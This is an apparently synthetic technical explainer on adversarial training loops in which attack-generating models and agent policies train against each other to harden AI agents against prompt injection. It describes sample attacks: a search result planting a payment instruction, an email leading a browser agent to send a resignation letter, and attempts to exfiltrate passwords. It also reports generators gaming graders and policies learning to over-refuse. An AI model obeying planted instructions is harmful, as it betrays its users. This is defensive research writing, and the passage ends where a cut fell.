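# Adversarial training loops between scenario generators and agent policies

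## What the training loop is and the game behind it

An adversarial training loop is a method for making an AI agent safer by training it alongside a second model that learns to make it fail. The second model creates situations, the agent acts in them, and the agent is then trained on its failures. As the agent improves, old situations stop causing failures and the second model has to find new ones. Developers mostly use these loops against indirect prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in an email, web page or file so that an agent reading it drops its user's task and does something else. The largest published run is OpenAI's, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). Training the attacking model took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of the company's recent main models. OpenAI then used that model's attacks in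 training GPT-5.6.

### One task, from page to verdict

For example, a user might ask an assistant with access to their email and browser for the cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco. The assistant has the user's password because some tasks require a login. Before the assistant reads the search results, the attacking model adds a passage to the page designed to make the assistant type the password into a form. The assistant reads the altered page and chooses an action, such as clicking on a flight or filling in the form. At the end, a judge checks whether private data got out and whether the user got the flight.

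*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, a very similar system built on a collection of simulated web tasks. The attacking model adds a passage at every step of a task, and a task lasts at most five steps. ARLAS detects leaks by using plain string matching to search what the agent types for any piece of an invented user's data. The simulated site reports whether the task succeeded.

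The assistant is the *policy*, a rule (here a neural network) that maps what the agent observes to its next action. The attacking model is the *scenario generator*, or generator, though most papers call it the attacker or adversary. A search procedure that mutates old attacks can fill the same role instead of a trained model. A *rollout* is one complete run of a task, from the first observation to the verdict. The *reward* is the number that the verdict assigns to each side, and training makes high-reward behavior more likely. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model at one point in training. A *frozen opponent* is a model whose weights stay fixed while the other side trains. The *attack success rate* is the share of generated attempts in which the policy commits the targeted failure.

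Wang and colleagues saved checkpoints of both models and played them against each other on tasks held back from training. The loop helped Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model, but left much room for improvement. The final generator got data out of the untrained policy in 55% of episodes and out of the final policy in 37%. Under the same attacks, the untrained policy finished 15% of its tasks and the final policy finished 33%. Qwen3 14B leaked much less to begin with, and its security did not clearly improve. The final generator succeeded against the untrained policy 12% of the time and against the final policy 17%.

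### The min-max objective

The loop has a compact mathematical form. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with weights $\theta$ and $g_\phi$ for the generator with weights $\phi$. The generator draws a scenario $x$, the policy acts in it and produces a rollout $\tau$, and the loss $\ell(\tau)$ is 1 if the policy commits the targeted failure and 0 if it does not. The aim is then

$$\min_\theta \; \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g_\phi,\; \tau \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\,[\,\ell(\tau)\,]$$

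The expectation in the formula is the attack success rate of one generator against one policy. Maximizing over the generator weights finds the generator with the highest success rate against that policy. Minimizing over the policy weights then finds the policy for which this highest rate is lowest.

A policy that scores low on the whole expression resists every generator the maximum ranges over, which is a much stronger property than resisting a collected set of attacks. But Wallace and colleagues let their generator alter only a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, so a policy that succeeds in their game may still fail against an attacker who controls two web pages at once.

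A policy can also win easily by refusing to do anything, because it then never leaks a password. A loss that counts only leaks rewards this useless policy, so practical loops score how well the policy does its task as well.

### A small game

In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The objective above describes such a game because the two sides push the same number in opposite directions. In a small version, the generator can attack by email or by web page, and the policy can guard email, guard web or guard both. The entries give the chance that an attack succeeds.

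| Policy | Email attack | Web attack |
|---|---|---|
| Guard email | 20% | 80% |
| Guard web | 80% | 20% |
| Guard both | 30% | 30% |

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. If the policy guards email, the generator's best response is the web attack, which succeeds 80% of the time. If the generator only sends email attacks, the policy's best response is to guard email. A *mixed strategy* is a random choice among the options with set probabilities, such as a coin flip between the two attacks. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, possibly mixed, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

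Here "guard both", paired with a coin-flipping generator, is an equilibrium. Against the coin flip, "guard both" fails 30% of the time, while "guard email" and "guard web" each fail 50% of the time (the average of 20% and 80%), so the policy can't do better by switching. The generator can't either, since both attacks succeed equally often against "guard both". The value of the game, meaning the attack success rate at equilibrium, is 0.3.

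The policy can't do better by mixing habits either. Across the two attacks, "guard both" has an average failure rate of 0.3 and each of the other habits averages 0.5, so any mixture that includes one of the others averages above 0.3. The worse of its two failure rates must then also exceed 0.3, and a generator will find the attack that produces it. "Guard both" is therefore the only policy that holds the generator to 0.3. The coin flip forms an equilibrium with "guard both", but so does any other generator that sends between one sixth and five sixths of its attacks by email.

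"Guard both" is never the best response to a single pure attack, because guarding only the channel under attack fails just 20% of the time. A loop that always picks the best response to the latest attack can therefore cycle without reaching the equilibrium.

A strategy's *exploitability* is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it beyond the equilibrium value. "Guard email" has exploitability 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A policy that flips a coin between guarding email and guarding web fails half the time against either attack, so its exploitability is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. "Guard both" has exploitability zero.

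Nobody can write out such a table for a language-model agent, because the possible attacks include every text that fits on a page. A developer can instead freeze the policy and use reinforcement learning to train an opponent against it, since fixing one player turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) bases its measure on this method. The trained opponent is only an approximate best response, so the measure gives a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is, and a generator that fails to break a policy may have been trained badly.

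### What an equilibrium would guarantee

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) starts from the result that zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions always have at least one Nash equilibrium. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive a safety theorem for chat models from the same theory. Their reward runs from −1 to 1, and a bare refusal scores 0. The defending model can secure 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If it scored below 0 on some prompt, the attacker would gain by sending only that prompt, so the pair would not be at equilibrium. Every response at equilibrium therefore scores 0 or more, which Liu and colleagues count as safe.

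The argument is valid, but "safe" means only that the reward model gave the response a passing score, and reward models make mistakes. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues concede that exact convergence is hard to achieve in practice.

### Why real loops are only roughly zero-sum

Wang and colleagues call their game zero-sum, which is nearly true. If the policy leaks, the generator receives +1 and the policy −1, and the rewards are reversed if the policy finishes the task. But if the policy fails the task or runs out of steps without leaking anything, both receive −1.

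Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, describe their game as general-sum rather than zero-sum, meaning that the two payoffs need not cancel. Their policy earns 1 for finishing the user's task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing, and −1 whenever an attack succeeds. The generator earns 1 for a successful attack and 0.05 for a well-formed one that fails, whether or not the policy finishes the task. When a well-formed attack fails, the two rewards therefore add up to 1.05 if the policy finished the task and −0.15 if it did not.

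*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety games are nonzero-sum by nature. In a zero-sum game, the generator receives the negative of the policy's reward, so it can win easily by making the policy produce gibberish, which counts as neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. A policy trained against such a generator learns little about real attacks. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the generator when the policy gives the wrong kind of answer, either by complying with a harmful request or by deflecting a harmless one.

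This realism weakens the theoretical guarantee. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy caps the loss against any opponent in the game. In a general-sum game, equilibrium guarantees only that neither side gains by changing its policy alone, so an attacker whose aims differ from the training generator's might do more damage. A general-sum game may also have several equilibria with different payoffs. Paulus and colleagues recover a single equilibrium by penalizing each model for drifting from a reference model, but their proof assumes that the probability of every response can be adjusted separately, which a neural network's shared weights do not allow.

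### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than language models. In 1990 Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order, against a second population of test inputs that scored by making the networks fail. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, credits Hillis with bringing co-evolution into the field. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew developed the competitive version in 1997 on the games of Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, and kept a "hall of fame" of past champions as extra opponents. Work on image classifiers later made the min-max formula familiar in deep learning. Researchers were already training classifiers on deliberately perturbed images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described this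 practice as an inner search for the small change to each image that most raises the loss, and an outer search for weights that withstand it. They traced such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The same year, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the contest to agents that act. Simulated robots learned to walk and swim while a second network learned how to push them off balance.

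### Three schedules

The min-max formula does not settle which side trains when. Developers use three schedules: a fixed set of attacks, alternating phases, and simultaneous updates.

With a fixed set, the developer gathers attacks beforehand and trains the policy on them. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) place most trained defenses against prompt injection in this group, and note that attackers who optimize against the finished model get past two of them, StruQ and Meta SecAlign. In an intermediate approach, the developer trains a generator once against the frozen policy, records its attacks, and then trains the policy on them.

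Zhang and colleagues found a real but modest gain from letting the generator keep learning when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model. An adaptive attacker compromised the untrained model in 41.3% of cases. Training on fixed attack templates lowered that rate to 31.0%, and co-training, in which generator and policy adapt to each other in one run, lowered it to 28.1%. Safe task completion rose from 39.6% to 46.7% with fixed templates and to 52.9% with co-training. Switching the reinforcement learning algorithm on the same fixed templates changed the attack success rate by almost nine points, three times as much as switching to co-training did, although each figure comes from a single trained checkpoint. Wallace and colleagues found a clearer benefit for direct prompt injections, where the attack is in the user's message. Policies trained against a learning generator improved faster and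 ended up more robust than policies trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen one could query the policy and revise its attacks.

In alternating phases, the developer freezes one side, trains the other for a while, and then swaps. Pinto and colleagues worked this way, and warned that a policy facing an adversary that never changes could overfit to it. The method is attractive because it is simple. With the opponent frozen, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can look for a best response, as *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. In practice, the phases usually end well before training reaches a best response. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) swaps sides after a set number of steps. It begins with a generator already trained against a frozen model, so that the policy does not dominate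 from the start. *DACE* (2026) also freezes each side in turn, but trains the policy on a mix of replayed and new attacks.

The phases need not be equal. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) runs two generator training jobs for each policy job, and skips the policy job if there are fewer than four successful attacks to learn from. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) compares equal turns with three adversary updates per policy update. Extra generator steps bring the loop closer to the formula, where the policy responds to the strongest generator available, not a half-trained one. They also require more computation. *UACER* (2025) attributes unstable training to the freeze-and-swap procedure itself.

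With simultaneous updates, both models learn throughout training instead of in alternating phases. Paulus and colleagues prefer this because they consider alternation inefficient and potentially unstable, and because real attacks shift as models change. ARLAS updates both sides in every iteration, though its policy also trains against older generators. OpenAI's generator trains against a collection of policies that are learning at the same time. Liu and colleagues have one network play both roles. Paulus and colleagues object that the ability to write harmful attacks on request itself makes a network unsafe as a defender.

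Alternating and simultaneous training differ less than their names suggest. ARLAS keeps both models' weights fixed while it collects a batch of rollouts, then updates both. If each phase of an alternating loop is shortened to a single update, the main difference left is that the side that goes second trains against an opponent one update newer.

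## How a generated failure becomes a training signal

Under any training schedule, each round of the loop has to produce a failure, confirm that it is genuine, and use it to update the weights. Wallace and colleagues describe these steps in detail for GPT-Red and publish some of the attacks it found.

### One attack through GPT-Red

In one published attack, a user asks an agent for a PDF agenda for a three-hour youth flag-football camp, and the agent searches the web for drills. GPT-Red, whose goal is financial theft, controls the text of a search result. It writes a passage that imitates the agent's reasoning and presents a payment instruction as one of the document's requirements. GPT-5.1 copied the instruction into the finished agenda, so parents who followed it would have wired their registration fees to the attacker's account. GPT-5.6 recognized the passage as malicious and ignored it.

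During GPT-Red's training, the system handles each attack in seven steps:

1. It draws a task, made up of a conversation and a set of files, and one of the policies in training.
2. It picks an insertion point, usually the output of a tool, and a goal such as deleting a directory or sending a secret key to an outside server. The generator also receives what a realistic attacker might know, typically the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point.
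3. The generator probes the policy. It drafts an attack, runs the policy on it, reads what the policy did, and revises. Once satisfied or out of time, it submits one final attack, and the system discards the practice runs.
4. The system checks whether the attack and the task are legitimate. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the policy resumes its work from that point.
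6. Graders check whether the attack reached its goal and whether the policy finished the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The probing in step 3 makes the attacks much stronger. The generator often sees the policy's actions and the probability the policy gave to each token, and it can write code that tests many variants at once. In one logged case, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. Wallace and colleagues compared probing with independent attempts, using an untrained attacker and the same number of queries to the policy. The attacker succeeded more often when it could revise its work, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

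Step 6 needs two verdicts because a policy can finish its task and obey the attacker in the same run, as in the camp agenda example, where the user still got a usable PDF. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model finished 61.1% of its tasks under adaptive attack but only 39.6% safely, so in more than a fifth of all cases it did what both the user and the attacker asked. A grader that checked only task completion would have rewarded those runs.

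### What the checks prevent

A generator can earn its reward in many ways that expose no real weakness, and reinforcement learning tends to find them. The most basic protection is to limit where the generator can write. For example, GPT-Red may not edit the file where users keep standing instructions for their agent. If it could, it would replace the user's instructions, and an agent that followed the new ones would be behaving correctly. Some tasks also require the attack to match the tool's normal output format or stay under a maximum length. Wallace and colleagues enforce these limits with ordinary code and language-model judges.

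Other checks keep the task meaningful. When GPT-Red replaces an image in a search result, the new image must preserve the facts needed to answer the user's question. When training covers harmful chat requests, the system rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. It also rejects conversations that no plausible user would have.

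None of this helps if the grader is wrong. In one direct prompt injection task, the system's instructions banned Unicode symbols and pictograms, and the generator produced a request for a reply in Chinese. The grading code counted the Chinese characters as a violation, so the generator won. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacking models commonly exploited such ambiguous cases. A policy trained on that verdict might learn to avoid Chinese, which has no security value. Another generated attack requested a data structure nested at least fifty levels deep, which was meant to make the policy lose track of the brackets and produce invalid output. That failure was real, but it showed weak counting rather than a tendency to obey attackers.

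*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) presents a set of training tasks whose design avoids most of these problems. The tasks teach the *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking in which the system's instructions outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and text returned by tools comes last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. Guo and colleagues chose underlying tasks that are very easy, such as including the word "kiwi" in every answer, and that an attacker can't make hard. A word-counting task wouldn't qualify, because an attacker could supply thousands of words to count.

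Each task comes with a short Python grader. The attacker writes only the lower-ranked message, so the rule the grader enforces never changes. Guo and colleagues test every grader on sample answers that should pass and others that should fail, then review the tasks by hand. They leave out jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful content out of a model, because code can't judge those objectively. Because the tasks must be gradable by code, they look little like an agent's real work. The training still carried over, and the resulting model reached a near-perfect score on OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections against agents.

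### From a verdict to a weight update

The most direct way to use a verdict is as a live reward. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model make several attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the generator writes 16 attacks for each harmful behavior and earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the generator nothing,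 which becomes a serious problem when one side dominates.

A single pass-or-fail number gives the policy little guidance about what it should have done. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) splits the policy's reward into separate parts. It replays a task up to the moment when the agent reads the planted text, lets the policy generate several possible next steps, and scores each one. A step scores 2 for recognizing and refusing the attack, −0.5 for an unclear response, and −8 for obeying the attacker. It also scores 1.2 if it advances the user's task, −0.15 if it makes no progress, and −2.5 if it wastes the turn. Badly formatted output receives a small penalty. A step that refuses the attack and advances the task therefore scores 3.2, while one that refuses the attack but wastes the turn scores −0.5.

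Yang and colleagues train the policy on standardized rewards rather than those raw totals. Their variant of GRPO standardizes each part of the reward separately before adding the parts together, so the 8-point penalty does not overwhelm the progress score. If every response in a group either refuses (+2) or obeys (−8), standardizing produces the same advantages as rewards of +1 and −1 would, so the extra severity matters only when some responses are unclear. Standardizing the parts separately does seem to help. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of prompt injections against tool-using agents, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against the full method, compared with 11.0% against a version using ordinary GRPO.

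*Preference pairs* turn a failure into a comparison instead of a score. The developer stores the policy's unsafe answer $y^-$ next to a safe answer $y^+$ to the same input $x$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual training method, minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

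Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training reacts to a given shift in probability. The loss falls as the policy favors the safe answer more than the reference copy did. The method takes little compute because it needs no new rollouts, but the pairs become less representative of the policy's behavior as the policy changes.

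To become a training signal, a generated failure also needs to be paired with a good safe answer. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* pairs each harmful chat answer with a short refusal. A refusal is the wrong response for an agent under prompt injection, which should ignore the planted text and continue its task. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) avoids needing a judge by choosing two conflicting text-processing instructions simple enough to write as Python programs. Running the programs produces the correct response to each instruction, and the two outputs form the pair.

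With *supervised corrections*, the policy imitates complete examples of good behavior. Yang and colleagues rewrite successful attacks into runs where the agent declines the attacker's request and continues with its original plan, then train on these before any reinforcement learning. Imitation alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 36.4% to 14.4%, but the policy completed only 41.9% of its tasks safely under attack, slightly below the untrained model's 43.2% and far below the full method's 83.1%.

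Zhang and colleagues put the supervised stage last and got a much larger effect. After co-training, they ran the saved generators against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and kept only runs in which the stronger model finished its task and resisted every attack. They trained their own policy to imitate 5,760 such runs. The success rate of attacks on this policy fell from 25.8% to 0.2%, and its rate of safe task completion rose from 54.8% to 76.2%. When they froze the policy and trained the generator further, the generator still succeeded in at most 0.6% of the runs in which it got to attack.

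To find the source of the gain, Zhang and colleagues varied the starting policy and the attacks the stronger models faced, while holding the amount of data and training constant. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Starting policy | Examples made under fixed attacks | Examples made under co-trained generators |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-trained | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Co-training supplied both a better starting policy and better attacks. But the top left cell involves no co-training, and its 15.0% is well below the 25.8% that co-training achieved by itself. Much of the final robustness therefore came from imitating stronger models. A developer whose policy is already the strongest model available can't copy this step directly.

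Finally, a developer can mix a *stored set of attacks* into the training of a later model. That model still learns from live rewards, but the generator that produced the attacks has finished learning. OpenAI used GPT-Red this way for GPT-5.6. The company said in its July 2026 announcement that it kept the two models separate to prevent outsiders from getting access to the attack skills it had deliberately trained into GPT-Red. A stored set is also easy to filter and reuse, but the generator no longer responds to the model in training. Guo and colleagues chose a compromise in which the attacker's weights never change, but it probes the current policy before each attack. Its attacks become harder during training because the policy giving it feedback keeps improving.

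### Why benign tasks belong in the mix

If every training example contains an attack, training always rewards suspicion. The policy can learn to refuse whenever it sees a password or to stop work whenever a web page contains an instruction. These shortcuts score well in training but make the agent useless for ordinary tasks that involve passwords or instructions on web pages.

Yang and colleagues measured several defenses that combined low attack success with low task completion. SecOPD, which retrains the model, held attacks on AgentDojo to a 4.6% success rate. But even without any attack, the model completed only 27.3% of its tasks, down from 63.2% before the defense. TSGuard, a separate filter that screens an agent's actions, let through 3.4% of attacks on an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, but under attack that agent safely completed none of its tasks.

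Developers counter over-refusal through both the reward and the training data. When Yang and colleagues removed the progress score, which rewards usefulness, from their method, safe task completion under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2% and the policy drifted toward refusing too much. Attack success also rose, from 4.2% to 11.9%. Yang and colleagues also reserve a quarter of the training prompts for tasks with no attack. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* adds, for every 64 attack pairs, up to 32 harmless pairs that favor the original model's helpful answer over a refusal. In its three runs, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0 to 3.6 percentage points.

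Ordinary harmless tasks may not be enough, because a policy can learn to tell them from attacks by surface features. Guo and colleagues therefore include harmless requests that an attacker has rewritten to look forbidden. For example, the system's instructions might give a password and say that it isn't confidential, so a policy that refuses to reveal it fails. They also add a few tasks for general skills, such as writing and tool use.

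The results were good, but some scores fell. On held-out tasks of the same kind, the share of harmless requests handled correctly rose from 79% to 100%. On an outside test of the same ability, it fell from 91% to 90%, so the policy had learned its own training tasks better than the general skill. Science and mathematics scores held steady. The model's chat answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a score for how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. In the GPT-Red announcement, OpenAI reports no loss of normal capabilities in GPT-5.6.

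### Scenarios that no policy could handle

A generator that builds the whole scenario can do more damage to the task than one that writes a single paragraph on a web page. It can make the task impossible, and it has an incentive to do so if it is rewarded only when the agent fails. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with simulated agents in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In one experiment, the generator placed the walls and the goal of a maze, and when rewarded for failure it tended to make the goal unreachable. In another, the generator applied forces to the joints of a hopping robot. Dennis and colleagues capped the generator's strength at first and lifted the cap after 300 rounds of training. The robot's reward then fell to zero and stayed there, because nothing the robot tried made any difference.

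Their remedy is to pay the generator for *regret*, which is the best return any policy could achieve in a scenario minus the return of the policy in training. (A *return* is the total reward from one run.) Writing $U(\pi, x)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in scenario $x$,

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, x) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', x) - U(\pi, x)$$

Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest flight on a web page, and it earns a reward of 1 if it finds the flight without leaking anything and 0 otherwise. The generator can either delete the prices or leave them in place and plant an instruction that fools the agent 70% of the time.

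| Altered page | Best achievable return | Policy's return | Generator's pay for failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices deleted | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Instruction planted | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A generator rewarded for failure always deletes the prices, which teaches the policy nothing, while one rewarded for regret plants the instruction. Once training raises the policy's return on that page to 0.9, regret falls to 0.1, and the generator has to look for a new weakness.

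Nobody knows the best achievable return in a complicated scenario, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, in a method they call PAIRED. The generator builds a scenario, and the policy and the second agent each attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the policy's average return. This estimate is the reward for the generator and the second agent, and its negative is the reward for the policy. If agents get a bonus for finishing quickly, the generator gets the most reward from the easiest scenario that the policy still fails, so difficulty rises gradually as the policy improves.

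A single success by the second agent on the page with the planted instruction gives the correct estimate of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. But if the second agent fails every time, the estimate is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, which is lower than the score for the page with no prices. The generator then avoids a page that the policy could still learn from. If the policy also failed every time, the estimate would be 0, the same as for a hopeless page.

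Dennis and colleagues prove that the policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the generator and the second agent jointly play their best response, but they note that learning with several agents may not converge. In their experiments, the PAIRED policy reached the goal in 18% of trials on a hard maze that none of the agents had seen. Policies trained on random mazes or against a generator rewarded for the policy's failures never reached it. On a second layout, the labyrinth, the PAIRED policy succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the policy trained against the generator rewarded for failures.

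### What goes wrong with regret estimates

Later methods often drop the second agent and estimate regret from the policy's own predictions. *TRACED* (2025) explains that regret has to be approximated because the optimal policy is unknown in complex environments. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) describes an estimate called *positive value loss*, which measures how far results exceed what the policy predicted. Another estimate takes the highest return the policy has ever achieved in a scenario and subtracts the return it currently predicts.

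Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the policy always failed to levels it always solved. Neither estimate identified the levels where the policy had the most left to learn. The estimate based on the best past return rose slightly with the policy's success rate, and positive value loss was so noisy that it often gave high scores to levels the policy had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that a robot with a narrow view of its surroundings predicts its own returns badly. They found that regret works well in settings simple enough to compute it exactly, so their criticism applies to the estimates, not the objective. It also doesn't apply directly to PAIRED's second agent, which they did not test in this analysis.

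*No Regrets* (Rutherford et al., 2024) proposes scoring each scenario by its *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. The score is highest when the policy succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Training on high-learnability levels beat the regret-based methods in all four of the paper's test environments. The formula is also the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, so it favors the scenarios where GRPO gets the most contrast between attempts. This scoring is awkward for security training, because an attack that works every time is the one a developer most needs to fix, yet it scores zero, the same as a scenario that no policy could handle. True regret would give that attack the highest possible score.

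Language-model researchers have tried other ways to keep scenarios solvable. *GenEnv* (2025) rewards the generator for bringing the agent's success rate close to a chosen target. In *SENTINEL* (2026), a model first carries out a sequence of tool calls that achieves some goal, and another step then writes a user request to match. Since those calls have already worked once, the task must be possible.

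*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret without a second agent. A single language model writes a training environment as a Python program, along with a hint about how to solve it. The model then attempts the task with and without the hint, and the difference in return becomes the reward for designing the environment. An impossible task earns no reward because the hint doesn't help. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE beat the strongest method using fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight tests of reasoning, mathematics, science and coding. These tests measure ability, so they don't show whether hints work as well for finding security failures. The regret estimate also depends on the quality of the hint, since a useless hint makes a solvable task look impossible.

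Regret is easier to estimate for prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues build most of their scenarios from tasks they already use to train capable agents. As long as the attack leaves the necessary information in place, a policy can finish the task by ignoring the planted text. The return without the attack is then a reasonable estimate of the best achievable return, and no second agent is needed. The rule about preserving facts in a replaced image is important because it keeps the task solvable, which makes failure a fair measure of regret.

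### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

Wallace and colleagues sorted some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a target model. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half, which is a harder test than a random split. They also held back one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. The share of attacks GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% on every held-out test, with a high of 89%.

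GPT-Red was separately tested against a series of OpenAI models in scenarios from a 2025 public competition that it had not trained on. It could probe each model before attacking. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues point out that real attackers would do worse, since the models were tested without the safeguards used in deployment. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that human contestants had written for the competition, including one that was wrongly graded a success until a human checked it.

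The largest change was on attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, like the one in the football camp example. In a direct prompt injection version of these attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 can't show that GPT-Red caused the whole difference, because these are production models several releases apart. GPT-5.6 may be more robust partly because it is more capable or because of other changes in its training. The models in between don't isolate GPT-Red's effect either, because OpenAI had been training on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. A better test would compare GPT-5.6 with a second version trained the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks.

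Most of the test attacks also came from GPT-Red or its predecessors, so they resembled the attacks GPT-5.6 was trained on. Human contestants wrote others, but they did so before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt their attacks to it. A new generator trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would give a better estimate of how exploitable it is.

Guo and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison on a smaller scale, because they tested the same model before and after training. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model. The attacker's weights were frozen, so the result supports training on generated attacks but doesn't show whether the generator should learn too.

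### Patching a deployed browser agent

OpenAI also runs a version of the loop on a released product, ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click, type and navigate for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a generator, itself a language model, to attack this agent. Before committing to an attack, the generator sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. This gives the generator an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

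In one case the generator planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. Some of the attacks the generator found take tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated tests looked for a single wrong action.

Whenever a new kind of attack succeeds, OpenAI trains an updated agent against its best generator, concentrating on the attacks that still work. In December 2025, after the generator had found a new class of attacks, the company gave all Atlas users an agent trained this way. It published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

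Besides retraining the agent, engineers use records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring system, the agent's safety instructions, and the safeguards in the surrounding software. These fixes can reach users without a new model. If real attackers find a technique first, OpenAI can imitate it in the simulator and put it through the same loop. The company expects this work to continue indefinitely because it considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI describes the same approach in the GPT-5.6 system card. It says it will run automated attacks throughout deployment, and that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a fix and tests again.

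## Overfitting to the current adversary

A policy in an adversarial training loop needs only the simplest change that defeats the attacks it currently faces. Suppose that in every attack in a training run, the attacker impersonates a system administrator. The policy could learn that text on a web page has no authority over it, or only learn to distrust text containing the word "administrator". Either lesson brings the loss close to zero, which leaves almost no training signal to favor the general lesson over the narrow one. The narrow lesson fails when an attacker impersonates someone else.

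Write $L(\theta, \phi)$ for the attack success rate of generator $\phi$ against policy $\theta$, and $\phi_t$ for the generator now in use. The policy's overfitting to that generator is the gap

$$\max_\phi L(\theta, \phi) - L(\theta, \phi_t)$$

The developer wants to lower the first term, but each policy update lowers only the second. In the small game of email and web attacks, a policy that guards email against a generator that only sends email has a gap of 60 points (80% minus 20%). A generator that keeps learning should find the web attack and close the gap, which takes one round when there are only two attacks. The most detailed evidence from a game with far more attacks comes from Go.

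### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

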